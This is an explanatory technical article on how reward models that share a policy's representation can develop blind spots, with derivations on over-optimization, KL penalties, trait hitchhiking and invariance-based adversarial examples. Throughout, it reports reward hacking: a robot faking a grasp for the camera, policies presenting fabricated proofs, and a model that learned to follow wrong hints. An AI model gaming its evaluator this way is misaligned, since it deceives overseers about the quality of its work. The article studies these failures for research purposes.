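# Blind spots when a reward model shares the policy's representation

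## What it means for a reward model to share the policy's representation

Developers usually train language models and image and video generators in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a large body of text, images or video. A second network then scores the model's outputs, and further training raises those scores. The model being trained is called the policy. Anything that scores its outputs is a judge. A reward model is a judge that learned to score from data and whose scores are used to train the policy.

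Most developers build a reward model from the policy itself or a closely related model, because this is cheap and often accurate. The reward model then represents each output in the same way the policy does, and that representation leaves out some information. If the missing information matters to people, such as the fine texture of a photograph, the reward model may be unable to score it, and training could degrade that aspect of the output while the score keeps rising.

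### The training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari players without access to the task's own reward. While the policy acted and produced video, a person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips and picked the better clip in each pair. At the same time, a network learned to score behavior from those choices, and the policy trained to raise its scores. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

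The order is similar for language models. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives three steps: train a model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then sample answers from the policy, score them with the reward model and optimize the policy. Lambert adds that these steps are now part of a longer process. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can train on the result of that check instead of a reward model's score. Learned reward models matter most for qualities that no program can verify, such as style or the look of a picture.

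The data are pairs: a prompt x, an output y⁺ that the person preferred, and an output y⁻ that the person rejected. The standard way to turn pairs into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and makes the probability of preferring one output depend on the difference between the two scores. The reward model r learns by minimizing

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two outputs score the same, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred output leads by two points, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap in points between two players estimates the chance that one beats the other. A pair can only teach the reward model about the ways in which its two outputs differ.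 If no pair sets a clean image against the same image with a faint grid over it, the loss contains no direct lesson about grids.

During policy training, developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has drifted from the model it started as. To calculate the divergence, developers take outputs that the policy now produces, divide each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The penalty is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy favors outputs that the starting model rarely produced. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximizes the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning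 from Human Feedback* (2024) adds that staying near the starting model keeps the samples within the range of text on which the reward model's scores are meaningful.

### Over-optimization

The penalty exists because the score used in training, called the proxy score, is only a stand-in for quality. Over-optimization is training past the point where a rising proxy score still indicates rising quality. Detecting it requires a held-out score, a second measure not used in training.

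Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models. They then trained a policy against one of the proxies and tracked the policy's gold score, which rose and then fell. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, α reflects the early gain and β the later loss. Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy can't explain the fall, because it would make the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score but never turn down.

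In the same experiments, the KL penalty worked much like early stopping. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL distance from the initial policy, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings. They also point out that a small, well-aimed change to a policy can greatly alter what it does, so a small KL divergence does not rule out a large change in behavior.

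More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Under that law, doubling the KL budget that the data can support requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons.

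Both experiments treat the gold model as the truth, so it matters whether that model shares a family with the others. Gao and colleagues drew policies from the GPT-3 series and gave all their reward models the GPT-3 architecture, so the gold curve would not have shown a flaw that every model of that kind fails to detect. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model from the Llama family and took both the proxies and the policy from the Qwen3 family, which makes the check somewhat more independent, though it is still not a human check.

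### Degrees of sharing

A typical reward model has an encoder, which turns the policy's output into a long list of numbers called a representation, and a small network called the reward head, which turns the representation into a score. In practice, the encoder is most or all of a large pretrained network, called the backbone. Reward models differ in how much of this network they have in common with the policy.

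A reward model can share the policy's representation by using the same frozen autoencoder. Most modern image and video generators work in a latent space, the space of codes that an autoencoder produces by compressing images. A decoder turns the finished code back into pixels. A latent reward model scores the code without decoding it. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) introduced one such model, LRM. A version built on the generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 could also train Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different network with the same autoencoder, but was ineffective on SDXL, which has a different autoencoder.

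In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) built their reward model, DiNa-LRM, on a copy of the backbone of the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, and used DiNa-LRM to train that same generator. They tried both freezing the copy beneath a new reward head and lightly fine-tuning it.

*CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) attaches a reward head to a video generator's own internal layers. Training the reward model updates only the head, but training the generator updates the backbone they share, so the head's input representation shifts as training goes on.

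For language models, the reward model and the policy usually descend from the same pretrained model. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) describes the common recipe, which is to take the fine-tuned model from which the policy starts and add one layer that outputs a score. Meta did something similar for its chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), it started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a number. The two networks then train separately, so their representations can diverge.

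The policy and the reward model can be the same network. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model write four answers to each prompt and then grade them from 0 to 5 against a written rubric. The best and worst answers became a preference pair for the next round of training. Over three iterations, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a standard test, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports using the same idea in a frontier model. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy network replaces scalar reward models and grades answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing.

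These arrangements can't be ranked simply by risk. A judge that reads only a frozen autoencoder's codes shares just a small part of the image generator, yet it cannot recover detail that the compression removed. A reward model initialized from the same model as the policy starts with identical backbone weights, but its own training can teach it distinctions that the original model made poorly. A model that judges itself shares everything and can still reason at length before giving a grade, which a reward head cannot do.

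### Why builders share

The most obvious reason to share the policy's representation is to save compute and memory. A judge that works on pixels needs the decoder to run first, and some training methods must also carry gradients back through the decoder. Liu and colleagues cut peak memory by 51.4% compared with a leading pixel-space judge. For LRM and Stable Diffusion 1.5, building the judge and training the generator took 23 GPU-hours in total, compared with 80 for the closest pixel-space method.

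A reward model built from the generator is also suited to scoring partly generated images. Image generators start from noise and refine it over many steps. Halfway through, a reward model that works on pixels has only a blurred guess at the final image to score, unlike the clear pictures it was trained on. A copy of the generator, however, has processed noisy latents since pretraining.

For text, the argument for sharing a representation is about knowledge. Meta said it started the reward model from the chat model because the reward model then "knows" what the chat model knows. A reward model that lacks a fact the policy has might prefer an invented answer to a correct one. This is a good argument, but shared knowledge only helps with errors that one of the two models could have detected. Starting both from the same weights may well make errors that neither can detect more common.

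### A blind spot in a human judge

A network is invariant to a change in its input if the change doesn't affect the network's representation or score. Many invariances are useful, such as when an essay's font doesn't affect its score. A blind spot is an invariance to something that people judging the output would care about.

The best-known example involves a human judge and no shared network. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. The people comparing clips saw the scene from one camera, and the robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a real grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth, without changing the evaluators' standards.

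### Two claims

The worry about shared representations is often put as a single thought. It contains two claims, and they need different evidence.

First, the reward model inherits the encoder's invariances. With a frozen encoder E and a reward head h, the score of an output y is h(E(y)). If E gives two outputs exactly the same representation, every possible head must give them the same score, no matter how many preference pairs it learns from. Experiments are needed to determine whether real encoders merge outputs that people would tell apart, or place them so close together that a head in practice ignores the difference, and how much fine-tuning corrects this.

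The second claim is that training then concentrates change on qualities the reward model cannot detect. This does not follow from the first claim, because the reward does not directly encourage a change that leaves the score the same. Such a change needs another cause. The undetected quality may be hard to maintain, as real understanding is harder than the appearance of it, or it may shift as a side effect of changes that do raise the score. Full sharing might even offer some protection, since a policy whose own representation omits a quality has little means of manipulating it deliberately, though it can still damage it by accident.

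Liu and colleagues nearly connect the two claims when they list the limits of their judge. They write that scoring in latent space may underweight some pixel-level flaws, which preference optimization can then amplify. They propose adding a light check in pixel space for what they call "latent-invisible artifacts". Artifacts here are flaws that generation or training introduces, such as grid patterns or false textures.

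### Three ways for the judge to fail

When the proxy score rises and quality falls, a shared blind spot is only one possible cause.

The encoder may lose the information needed to detect a flaw. Two outputs that a person could tell apart then have the same representation, so no reward head can separate them. Researchers can test for this by freezing the encoder and training a new small network to detect the flaw from the representation alone. If even a capable network does no better than chance when given ample examples, the information is probably gone, and fixing the problem requires a different encoder or a second judge that doesn't use this encoder's representation.

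The encoder may instead keep the information while the reward head doesn't use it. In this case, the fresh network detects the flaw easily, but the flaw barely changes the reward score. The responses in the preference pairs may never have differed in that quality, or the people comparing them may not have minded the flaw. Training the reward head on new pairs that isolate the flaw could fix this without changing the encoder.

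The last possibility is that the policy's outputs have moved outside the data on which the judge was trained. The score may have tracked quality on familiar outputs but become unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Christiano and colleagues saw this when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. They addressed this by continuing to collect comparisons as the policy changed, and Meta likewise gathered new preference data on its latest chat models. Su and colleagues blame this failure for the collapse of video quality in their experiments, even though their judge shares a live backbone with the generator. A judge with an entirely separate encoder can fail in the same way, so a collapse under a judge that shares the policy's representation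 is weak evidence of an inherited blind spot until someone repeats the experiment with a separate judge.

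## What optimization does to features the reward cannot see

Simple mathematics shows that an ideal optimizer does not change an undetected feature unless that feature tends to occur with a detected one. Real training departs from this ideal in several ways, and most of the danger comes from those departures.

For a fixed prompt, x now stands for a whole output, whether text, image or video. The shared encoder φ maps x to a representation, and the reward head r gives it the score r(φ(x)). The policy gives x probability π0(x) before training and π(x) afterwards. The pre-image of a representation is the set of all outputs that φ maps to it.

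### What no reward head can recover

Let A record whether an output has some flaw, such as a faint grid across an image. The encoder computes φ(x) from x alone, and the head computes the score from φ(x) alone. The data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, applies to any chain of this kind:

I(A; r(φ(x))) ≤ I(A; φ(x)) ≤ I(A; x)

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A. Information about the flaw can decrease at each step of the chain but cannot increase.

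An encoder that does not represent a flaw usually still carries a little information about it, because flaws tend to accompany other features. Suppose that 20% of a generator's images have vivid color, that the grid appears in 30% of the vivid images and 5% of the rest, and that the encoder represents the color but not the grid. The grid then appears in 10% of images overall, and knowing the color reduces the uncertainty about whether it is present by only 0.06 bits, from 0.47. A head could learn that vivid images are riskier, but it could not distinguish a vivid image with the grid from the same image without it. A small network trained to find the flaw in the representation would also beat chance by using the color, so a sound test for whether the encoder represents the grid uses pairs of images that differ only in the grid.

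Fine-tuning φ removes the limit because the new encoder computes its representation from x rather than from φ(x). It can therefore retain up to I(A; x), which is all the information the output contains about the flaw. If the first ten layers stay frozen, the limit is instead set by the information in those layers' output. Fine-tuning is also not guaranteed to help if the preference pairs never differ in the grid.

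Compressing a photograph into a latent code permanently loses detail, so a judge that scores the code can't recover it. But when a generator produces the code and a decoder turns it into pixels, the code already determines every flaw in the picture. The inequality therefore allows a latent judge to detect even flaws that the decoder introduces, although the judge would have to learn, in effect, what the decoder does.

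Real encoders seldom give two different images exactly the same representation, but a reward can still miss small changes that barely affect the representation. In *ReDiF*, Tighkhorshid, Dehghanian and Rabiee (2025) trained a fast image generator to imitate a slow one, rewarding it for the similarity between the two generators' images as measured by frozen encoders. They point out that such a reward does not respond, to first order, to changes in the null space of the encoder's Jacobian. The Jacobian is the derivative of the representation with respect to the image, and its null space contains the small changes to the image that leave the representation the same to first order. A 512 × 512 color image consists of 786,432 numbers, so if an encoder summarizes it in 1,000, at least 785,432 independent directions of small change have no first-order effect on the score. Most of them may be noise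 that nobody would notice, but finding out how many of the others matter to people requires measurement.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Consider next what training does with such a judge. With the usual KL penalty, weighted by β, the policy maximizes

Σ π(x) r(φ(x)) − β Σ π(x) log( π(x) / π0(x) )

where both sums run over all outputs. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the solution. Add a multiplier λ for the constraint that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(x) to zero:

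r(φ(x)) − β( log( π(x) / π0(x) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0

Solve for π(x) and collect everything that does not depend on x into a constant Z:

π*(x) = π0(x) · exp( r(φ(x)) / β ) / Z

The best policy, π*, is the starting policy, π0, with each output's probability multiplied by an exponential factor that depends only on the output's score. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as Bayes' rule, with π0 as the prior and the exponential factor as the evidence. They also distinguish two ways to fail, which are having the wrong target π* and approximating it badly in training.

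Now take two outputs from the same pre-image. They have the same representation, so they have the same score and the same factor, and their ratio stays as it was:

π*(x₁) / π*(x₂) = π0(x₁) / π0(x₂)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that this holds for any two outputs with equal reward, whatever the value of β. *GARDO* (2025) applies the underlying general formula to diffusion models, the family that includes most image generators. The result is bad for diversity, the first paper's subject, because training never makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one. But it also limits undetected flaws, because training changes how often each representation occurs without changing how often the flaw occurs among outputs that share a representation. The flaw's overall rate can therefore never exceed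 the highest rate it had, under the starting policy, among outputs sharing a single representation.

In the example of vivid images with the grid, suppose the judge awards 1 point for vivid color and nothing for anything else. We set exp(1/β) = 16, so β is about 0.36. The vivid images, which have an initial probability of 0.2, get a weight of 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, and the others get 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. Dividing each weight by the total of 4 gives the new probabilities. The table compares these with the result for a judge that also subtracts 1 point for the grid.

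| Type of image | Before training | Judge blind to the grid | Judge that penalizes the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid, with grid | 6% | 24% | 2.0% |
| Vivid, no grid | 14% | 56% | 73.1% |
| Not vivid, with grid | 4% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Not vivid, no grid | 76% | 19% | 24.8% |
| All vivid images | 20% | 80% | 75.1% |
| All images with grid | 10% | 25% | 2.0% |

Under the blind judge, the share of images with the grid rises from 10% to 25%, only because vivid images become more common. The share of vivid images with the grid stays at 30%. Weakening the KL penalty further would move the share of vivid images toward 100% and the overall share with the grid toward 30%, but no higher. A policy that put the grid in 90% of vivid images would get no extra reward and would lose 0.23 points to the larger KL penalty. The judge that detects the grid almost eliminates it, but about five percentage points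 fewer images are vivid.

So a blind spot can do harm even under perfect optimization, but the harm is limited and predictable. It also depends on the grid being correlated with vividness in the starting policy. If the grid were equally common in vivid and other images, training would not change its rate, and if it were rarer in vivid images, training would reduce it.

### Traits that spread by correlation

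Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give this effect a name and a formula. A hitchhiking trait is one that the reward does not target but that training amplifies or suppresses anyway. For a trait that belongs to the output itself, the change in its average level after a training step is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

where s is the amount of the trait in an output and ω is the factor by which the step changed that output's probability. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how a trait's average changes under natural selection. In the worked example, ω is 4 for vivid images and ¼ for the others. Its covariance with the grid is 0.15, which is exactly the rise from 10% to 25%.

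Soubki and colleagues first checked the formula on a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. A hidden quality determined the reward. They added a trait that correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. Over 2,000 updates, the trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

The next experiment used a language model with half a billion parameters, trained on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt contained a hint from "another person", and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. When at least half of the training hints were right, in some runs the model ended up following almost every wrong hint in a separate test. This happened in one of three runs when the hints were right half the time, and in two of three when they were right 75% or 90% of the time. A model trained without hints answered 99%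 of the test questions correctly. The covariance formula matched the measured change to within 0.016 in every condition.

The close match is weak evidence about causes, because the Price equation is an identity that holds for any update. Soubki and colleagues describe it as accounting, not forecasting. Following hints also tended to earn reward when most hints were right. The experiment still shows how far a correlated habit can spread when the reward never covers the situations where the habit does damage.

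Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) give a cleaner example in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They taught a small language model to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly when a question was labeled A and refused when it was labeled B, and "Bob" did the reverse. Reinforcement learning on questions labeled A raised accuracy on them from 40% to 63%, while accuracy on the same questions labeled B fell from 40% to zero. The reward never covered questions labeled B, but training the model to answer as Alice also trained it to refuse them. In the terms above, the worst pre-image had a flaw rate of 100%, so the ceiling offered no protection.

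### When the penalty is absent

The guarantee about pre-images holds only with the KL penalty. Without the penalty, any policy that produces only top-scoring outputs is optimal. In the example, a policy that produces only vivid images with the grid gets the same reward as one that produces only clean vivid images, so which one results depends on the path of training.

Barzdukas and colleagues prove that ordinary policy-gradient training favors options that were already likely at the start. They analyze a softmax policy, which stores one adjustable number per option and turns these numbers into probabilities. If two options both earn the highest reward, the ratio of the more likely one's probability to the less likely one's grows steadily. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, a post by the research group Geodesic, explains why. Each update to an option's number is proportional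 to the option's probability multiplied by its advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds the current average. Two equally good options have the same advantage, so the more likely one receives the larger update and the ratio grows.

These equations can be applied to the example by treating "vivid with grid", "vivid without grid" and "not vivid" as three options. By the time 80% of images are vivid, the grid's share of vivid images has fallen from 30% to about 15%. If the grid had started in 70% of vivid images, its share would have risen to about 85%, well above the ceiling. Unpenalized training would thus tend to remove rare undetected flaws and entrench common ones. Geodesic adds that chance also affects the outcome when training on small samples, since two options that start out equally likely can end up with very different probabilities, depending on which one the policy samples first.

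### Shared parameters carry changes across

The formula for π* treats every output's probability as separately adjustable, but in a neural network the same parameters influence many features at once. An update that improves a detected feature can therefore change an undetected one.

Describe an output by a few continuous features, such as sharpness and grid strength, and let J be the derivative of these features with respect to the policy's parameters θ. A gradient step of size η changes the parameters by η·Jᵀ∇r, where ∇r is the direction in which the score rises fastest. The output then moves by

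Δx = η · JJᵀ∇r

The matrix JJᵀ describes how strongly the parameters link the features. If the judge detects only the first of two features, then ∇r = (1, 0). With JJᵀ = [[1, 0.6], [0.6, 1]], Δx is proportional to (1, 0.6), so the undetected feature moves 0.6 for each unit of the detected one. The judge neither rewards nor penalizes this movement. The off-diagonal entry could also be zero or negative, so leakage may leave a feature unchanged or even improve it.

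A penalty for straying from the starting policy eventually corrects some of this. If the penalty is half the squared distance from the starting output and the training steps are very small, the undetected feature peaks at 0.24 when the detected one reaches 0.61, then falls back to zero as the detected one approaches 1. Stopping early therefore leaves the side effect in place. The recovery also requires a policy that can move the features separately. If every parameter moves both by the same amount, both settle at 0.5 however long training continues.

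Language models have an equivalent. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified policy in which each output has fixed features and a score linear in them, and higher-scoring outputs are more probable. During training, an output's score changes with its own reward and with the rewards of other outputs, in proportion to how similar their features are, so an output can gain probability by resembling rewarded ones. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related equation for training on checkable problems, in which rewards earned on other prompts raise or lower the probability of a line of reasoning.

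If this simplified policy's features were exactly the judge's representation, two outputs in the same pre-image would have the same features and so the same probability under any parameters. Training could not make one more likely than the other. Full sharing might therefore protect against leakage within a pre-image, which requires a policy that distinguishes outputs the judge treats as identical. In this model, the risk arises when the policy's representation is more detailed than the judge's. This is probably true of image generators, since they must produce fine detail that a reward head can disregard.

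Tighkhorshid and colleagues saw what looks like this kind of drift. They planned to train their generator, based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, for 20 epochs without a KL penalty, and continued one run to 50. Image quality held for a few epochs past 20 and then declined, and by epoch 35 the images had structured artifacts that the reward did not penalize. Their explanation is that once the fast generator matched the slow one in everything the encoders detect, further training changed the images in ways the encoders do not detect. The evidence is a sequence of images from a single run. Because the encoders were separate from the generator, it is evidence about blind spots in the reward, but not about the effect of sharing a representation.

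If that explanation is right, adding encoders should help, because a change would then have to go undetected by every encoder, but the results are mixed. A reward built from four encoders scored best on both image collections, though its lead over CLIP, a widely used encoder of images and text, was small. On one collection, CLIP paired with one other encoder did worse than CLIP alone.

### Features that compete for a budget

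Sometimes a feature the reward model detects can improve only if one it doesn't detect gets worse. For example, if an answer's length is fixed, adding reassurance leaves fewer words for facts.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes the general case. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but limited resources prevent them from all rising together, and the machine's objective includes only some of them. The paper proves that if optimization settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it a little, spend the freed resources on an included attribute and increase its objective, so the state would not be final.

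Suppose v is the detected quality, u is the undetected one, v + u = 10, and the true value is √v + √u. An even split gives a value of 4.47, while optimizing v alone leads to v = 10 and u = 0, which gives 3.16. If a policy starts at v = 1 and u = 9, its value first rises from 4 to 4.47 at the even split, then falls to 3.16. Gao and colleagues measured the same rise and fall in language models. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found it in their example of a content recommender with four goals, of which the objective includes only two. Whichever two they chose, optimization eventually left the designer worse off than at the start.

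Under their second theorem, the loss has no limit if, roughly, no amount of one attribute can make up for an extreme shortage of another and the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. In the small example, u cannot go below zero, so the value never drops below 3.16.

In this model, the failure lies in the reward head or its training data, so fixing it would not require a new encoder. When v + u is always 10, an encoder that registers v has kept all the information about u, and a reward head trained on the right comparisons could learn to prefer v = 5. The theorem assumes a binding constraint and a score that always rises with v. If a policy has capacity to spare, or the judge stops rewarding v beyond some point, the undetected quality may survive.

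### Outputs the judge never learned to score

The judge will score some outputs outside its training data much too high, a danger that has little to do with what φ discards.

The formula for π* shows how much one scoring error can matter. In the example with a factor of 16 per point, suppose the starting policy produces a certain kind of broken image once in 100,000 attempts. If the judge mistakenly gives these images 5 points, their weight grows by 16⁵, or about a million, and they make up 72% of the best policy's output, even with the KL penalty in force. The ceiling from the pre-image result still holds, but it doesn't help here because the broken images have their own representation, in which the flaw rate is 100%.

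Testing the judge beforehand might not reveal the problem, because a sample of 10,000 images from the starting policy would have about a 90% chance of containing no broken images. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues more generally that estimates based on the starting policy's samples become unreliable once the trained policy concentrates on outputs the starting policy rarely produces.

Shang and colleagues offer some reassurance by proving that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are initially improbable, training on either one leads to nearly the same policy for some time. An output contributes to each update in proportion to its own probability, so a very rare output has almost no influence, however high its score. The policy with the highest reward may produce mostly broken images, but training may take a very long time to reach it.

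However, the guarantee weakens quickly, because the starting probability the bound permits shrinks exponentially with training time. Suppose the features have length 1, the rewards differ by at most 1 point, and the tolerance between the two policies is 1%. For the guarantee to hold at time 1, in the model's units, the problem outputs must start with a combined probability below about one in 1.1 million. At time 2, the limit is one in 24 billion. These are worst-case limits, and real training may stay safe for longer, but the bound does not justify ignoring rare errors in long runs.

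### Which errors are harmless

The result about rare outputs is part of a broader classification by Shang and colleagues, who sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training rather than their size. They also find that an error is usually harmless if the mistaken score is below the policy's initial average, because outputs that score below average generally lose probability anyway.

Some reward errors help training. Suppose the best output deserves 1 point, a mediocre one deserves 0.8 and everything else deserves −1. If the mediocre output is much more common at the start, training on these correct rewards shifts probability toward it and then stalls. A judge that wrongly gives the mediocre output −1 lets the policy move straight to the best one. In the same analysis, other errors do harm without ever producing a high score, because an overrated bad output can stall training in the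 same way.

The judge that ignores the grid makes a harmless error on images that are not vivid. It gives those with the grid 0 points instead of the correct −1, but 0 is already below the starting average of 0.2. The error matters on vivid images, where those with the grid receive 1 point instead of 0. That score is well above average, and these images are not rare, making up 6% of the total. A blind spot therefore does the most harm when it covers flaws in outputs that are otherwise attractive and fairly common.

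Shang and colleagues tested a practical version by training four language models against 13 reward models each. An accuracy measure that did not count the harmless below-average errors usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with those results stayed below 0.4, so the theory, which assumes a single prompt and exact gradients, explains only part of what makes a reward model good.

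### Compression, amplification and co-adaptation

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey, combine several of these ideas in one account, which they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Reward hacking is their term for policies that raise the score while undermining its purpose. They attribute it to three forces:

- Compression turns many human values into a simple score, so that different behaviors become indistinguishable.
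- Amplification is the pressure of training, which drives the policy toward behaviors that score well for little effort.
- Co-adaptation is the process in which policy and judge change in response to each other and may settle on blind spots that both have.

The first force closely matches the formalism here, since the survey's groups of behaviors with equal scores are the pre-images of the score. The survey overstates the second force when it claims that optimization "systematically forces the policy into the null space of the proxy evaluator". With a KL penalty, ideal optimization does not do this, because it does not favor any output over another with the same score.

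Their example of a fabricated argument that scores as well as a valid proof shows how harm can arise even when nothing favors fakes over valid proofs. Suppose that, on a hard problem, a policy writes a valid proof 1% of the time and a convincing fake 9% of the time, and otherwise admits failure. If the judge's reward makes both 16 times as likely relative to admitting failure, valid proofs rise to 6.4% of answers and fakes to 57.6%. Fakes are still nine times as common as valid proofs, but the policy now presents a fake in most of its answers. Fakes would displace valid proofs only if something else favored them, such as the advantage that unpenalized training gives to whatever is already common.

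Sharing a representation matters most when the judge and policy adapt together. The usual remedy for a failing judge is to collect fresh comparisons, but the head cannot learn from them about a flaw that a frozen φ discards. If the judge and policy share layers that keep changing, as in the video generator of Su and colleagues, the judge may lose the ability to distinguish some outputs. The pre-image result assumes a fixed φ, so in that case it no longer covers the whole run. The hypothesis is a way of organizing published findings, and the survey does not test it directly.

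### Predictions that an experiment could check

An experimenter could first work out how much of an artifact's rise comes from correlation alone. They would measure the artifact's rate before training within each group of outputs that the judge treats alike, then weight each rate by how common its group is after training. In the example, this predicts a rate of 25%. If the measured rate were 40%, no reweighting of the starting outputs could account for it.

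A useful control is to draw several outputs from the starting policy, without training it, and keep the one with the highest score, breaking ties at random. No parameters change, so no update can leak into features the reward doesn't measure, and the mix of outputs within each pre-image has to stay the same. In the example, keeping the best of seven gives vivid color in 79% of images and the grid in 25%. If a trained policy produces vivid color equally often but the grid more often, training added the excess.

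Each cause of that excess should leave a different trace. Leakage through shared parameters should appear from the first steps, and an experimenter can estimate its direction by taking one small step and measuring the artifact. Under a KL penalty, this leakage should peak and then recede if the policy is flexible enough. Losses from a binding budget should persist as long as the detected feature stays high. Failures outside the judge's training data should shrink when the judge learns from fresh comparisons of the new outputs, provided its encoder registers the flaw.

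Geodesic proposes varying the share of starting outputs that have some trait the reward ignores, then checking how common the trait is after training. The theory predicts that a KL penalty will preserve the trait's share among equally rewarded outputs. Without the penalty, a trait should become more common if most outputs start with it, and less common otherwise.

A test of sharing itself needs two judges with the same blind spot, one built on the policy's encoder and one on an unrelated encoder. With a fixed φ, the formulas for the optimum and for leakage depend on what the judge cannot detect, not on where its weights came from. The two judges should therefore do similar damage if they also agree on everything they do detect. If the judge built on the policy's encoder did more, sharing would cause harm beyond the blind spots it passes on.

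## Images that change while a network's response stays the same

The formulas above assume that a judge gives the same score to some outputs that people would tell apart. Among trained networks, image classifiers are the easiest to check for such blind spots, because a researcher can change an image while holding the classifier's response fixed, then ask people what they see.

### Two kinds of adversarial example

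An adversarial example is an input built to make a network fail. Most research on adversarial examples concerns changes that are too faint for people to notice but still flip the network's answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) studied the opposite failure, in which the image changes to show something else but the network's answer stays the same.

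Their definitions compare a classifier D with an oracle o, in practice a person, who gives an image's true class. Suppose someone changes an image x into x*.

- x* is a perturbation-based adversarial example if the classifier's answer changes and is now wrong: D(x*) ≠ D(x) and D(x*) ≠ o(x*).
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if the true class changes but the network's response does not: o(x*) ≠ o(x) and G(x*) = G(x).

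The response G can be the output of an internal layer, the full set of class scores or just the final choice of class. The pre-image gets larger from each of these to the next, because images with the same layer output must get the same scores, and images with the same scores must get the same class, but the reverse does not hold. In a reward model, the layer output corresponds to the representation and the class scores to the reward.

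The same image can be a perturbation-based or an invariance-based adversarial example, depending on the original image. If a classifier labels a picture of a 3 as an 8, the picture is perturbation-based if someone made it by altering a correctly classified 3, and invariance-based if someone made it by altering an 8.

### A network that loses nothing

An ordinary network's layers discard information, which makes it hard to explore the set of images that produce a given output. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a classifier, the fully invertible RevNet, in which every step can run backwards. Its output has as many numbers as the image. The first few, z_s, are the class scores. The rest, z_n, which the paper calls nuisance variables, don't affect the classification. Two different images never produce the same full output.

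This design reduces accuracy only slightly. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network's top answer was wrong 29.5% of the time, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, two standard classifiers.

Invertibility allows a simple test, which the researchers named metameric sampling. They run images A and B through the network, join A's class scores to B's nuisance variables, and run the network backwards:

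x_met = F⁻¹( z_s(A), z_n(B) )

The new image has exactly the same class scores as A. If those scores depended on everything that makes A look like its class, the new image should still belong to that class.

The first experiment used an artificial problem in which the right answer is known exactly. Points lie on one of two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the network must identify which sphere each point is on. It reached 100% accuracy on 100,000 test points. But metameric sampling found directions in which any point on the inner sphere could move to the outer one without changing the network's prediction.

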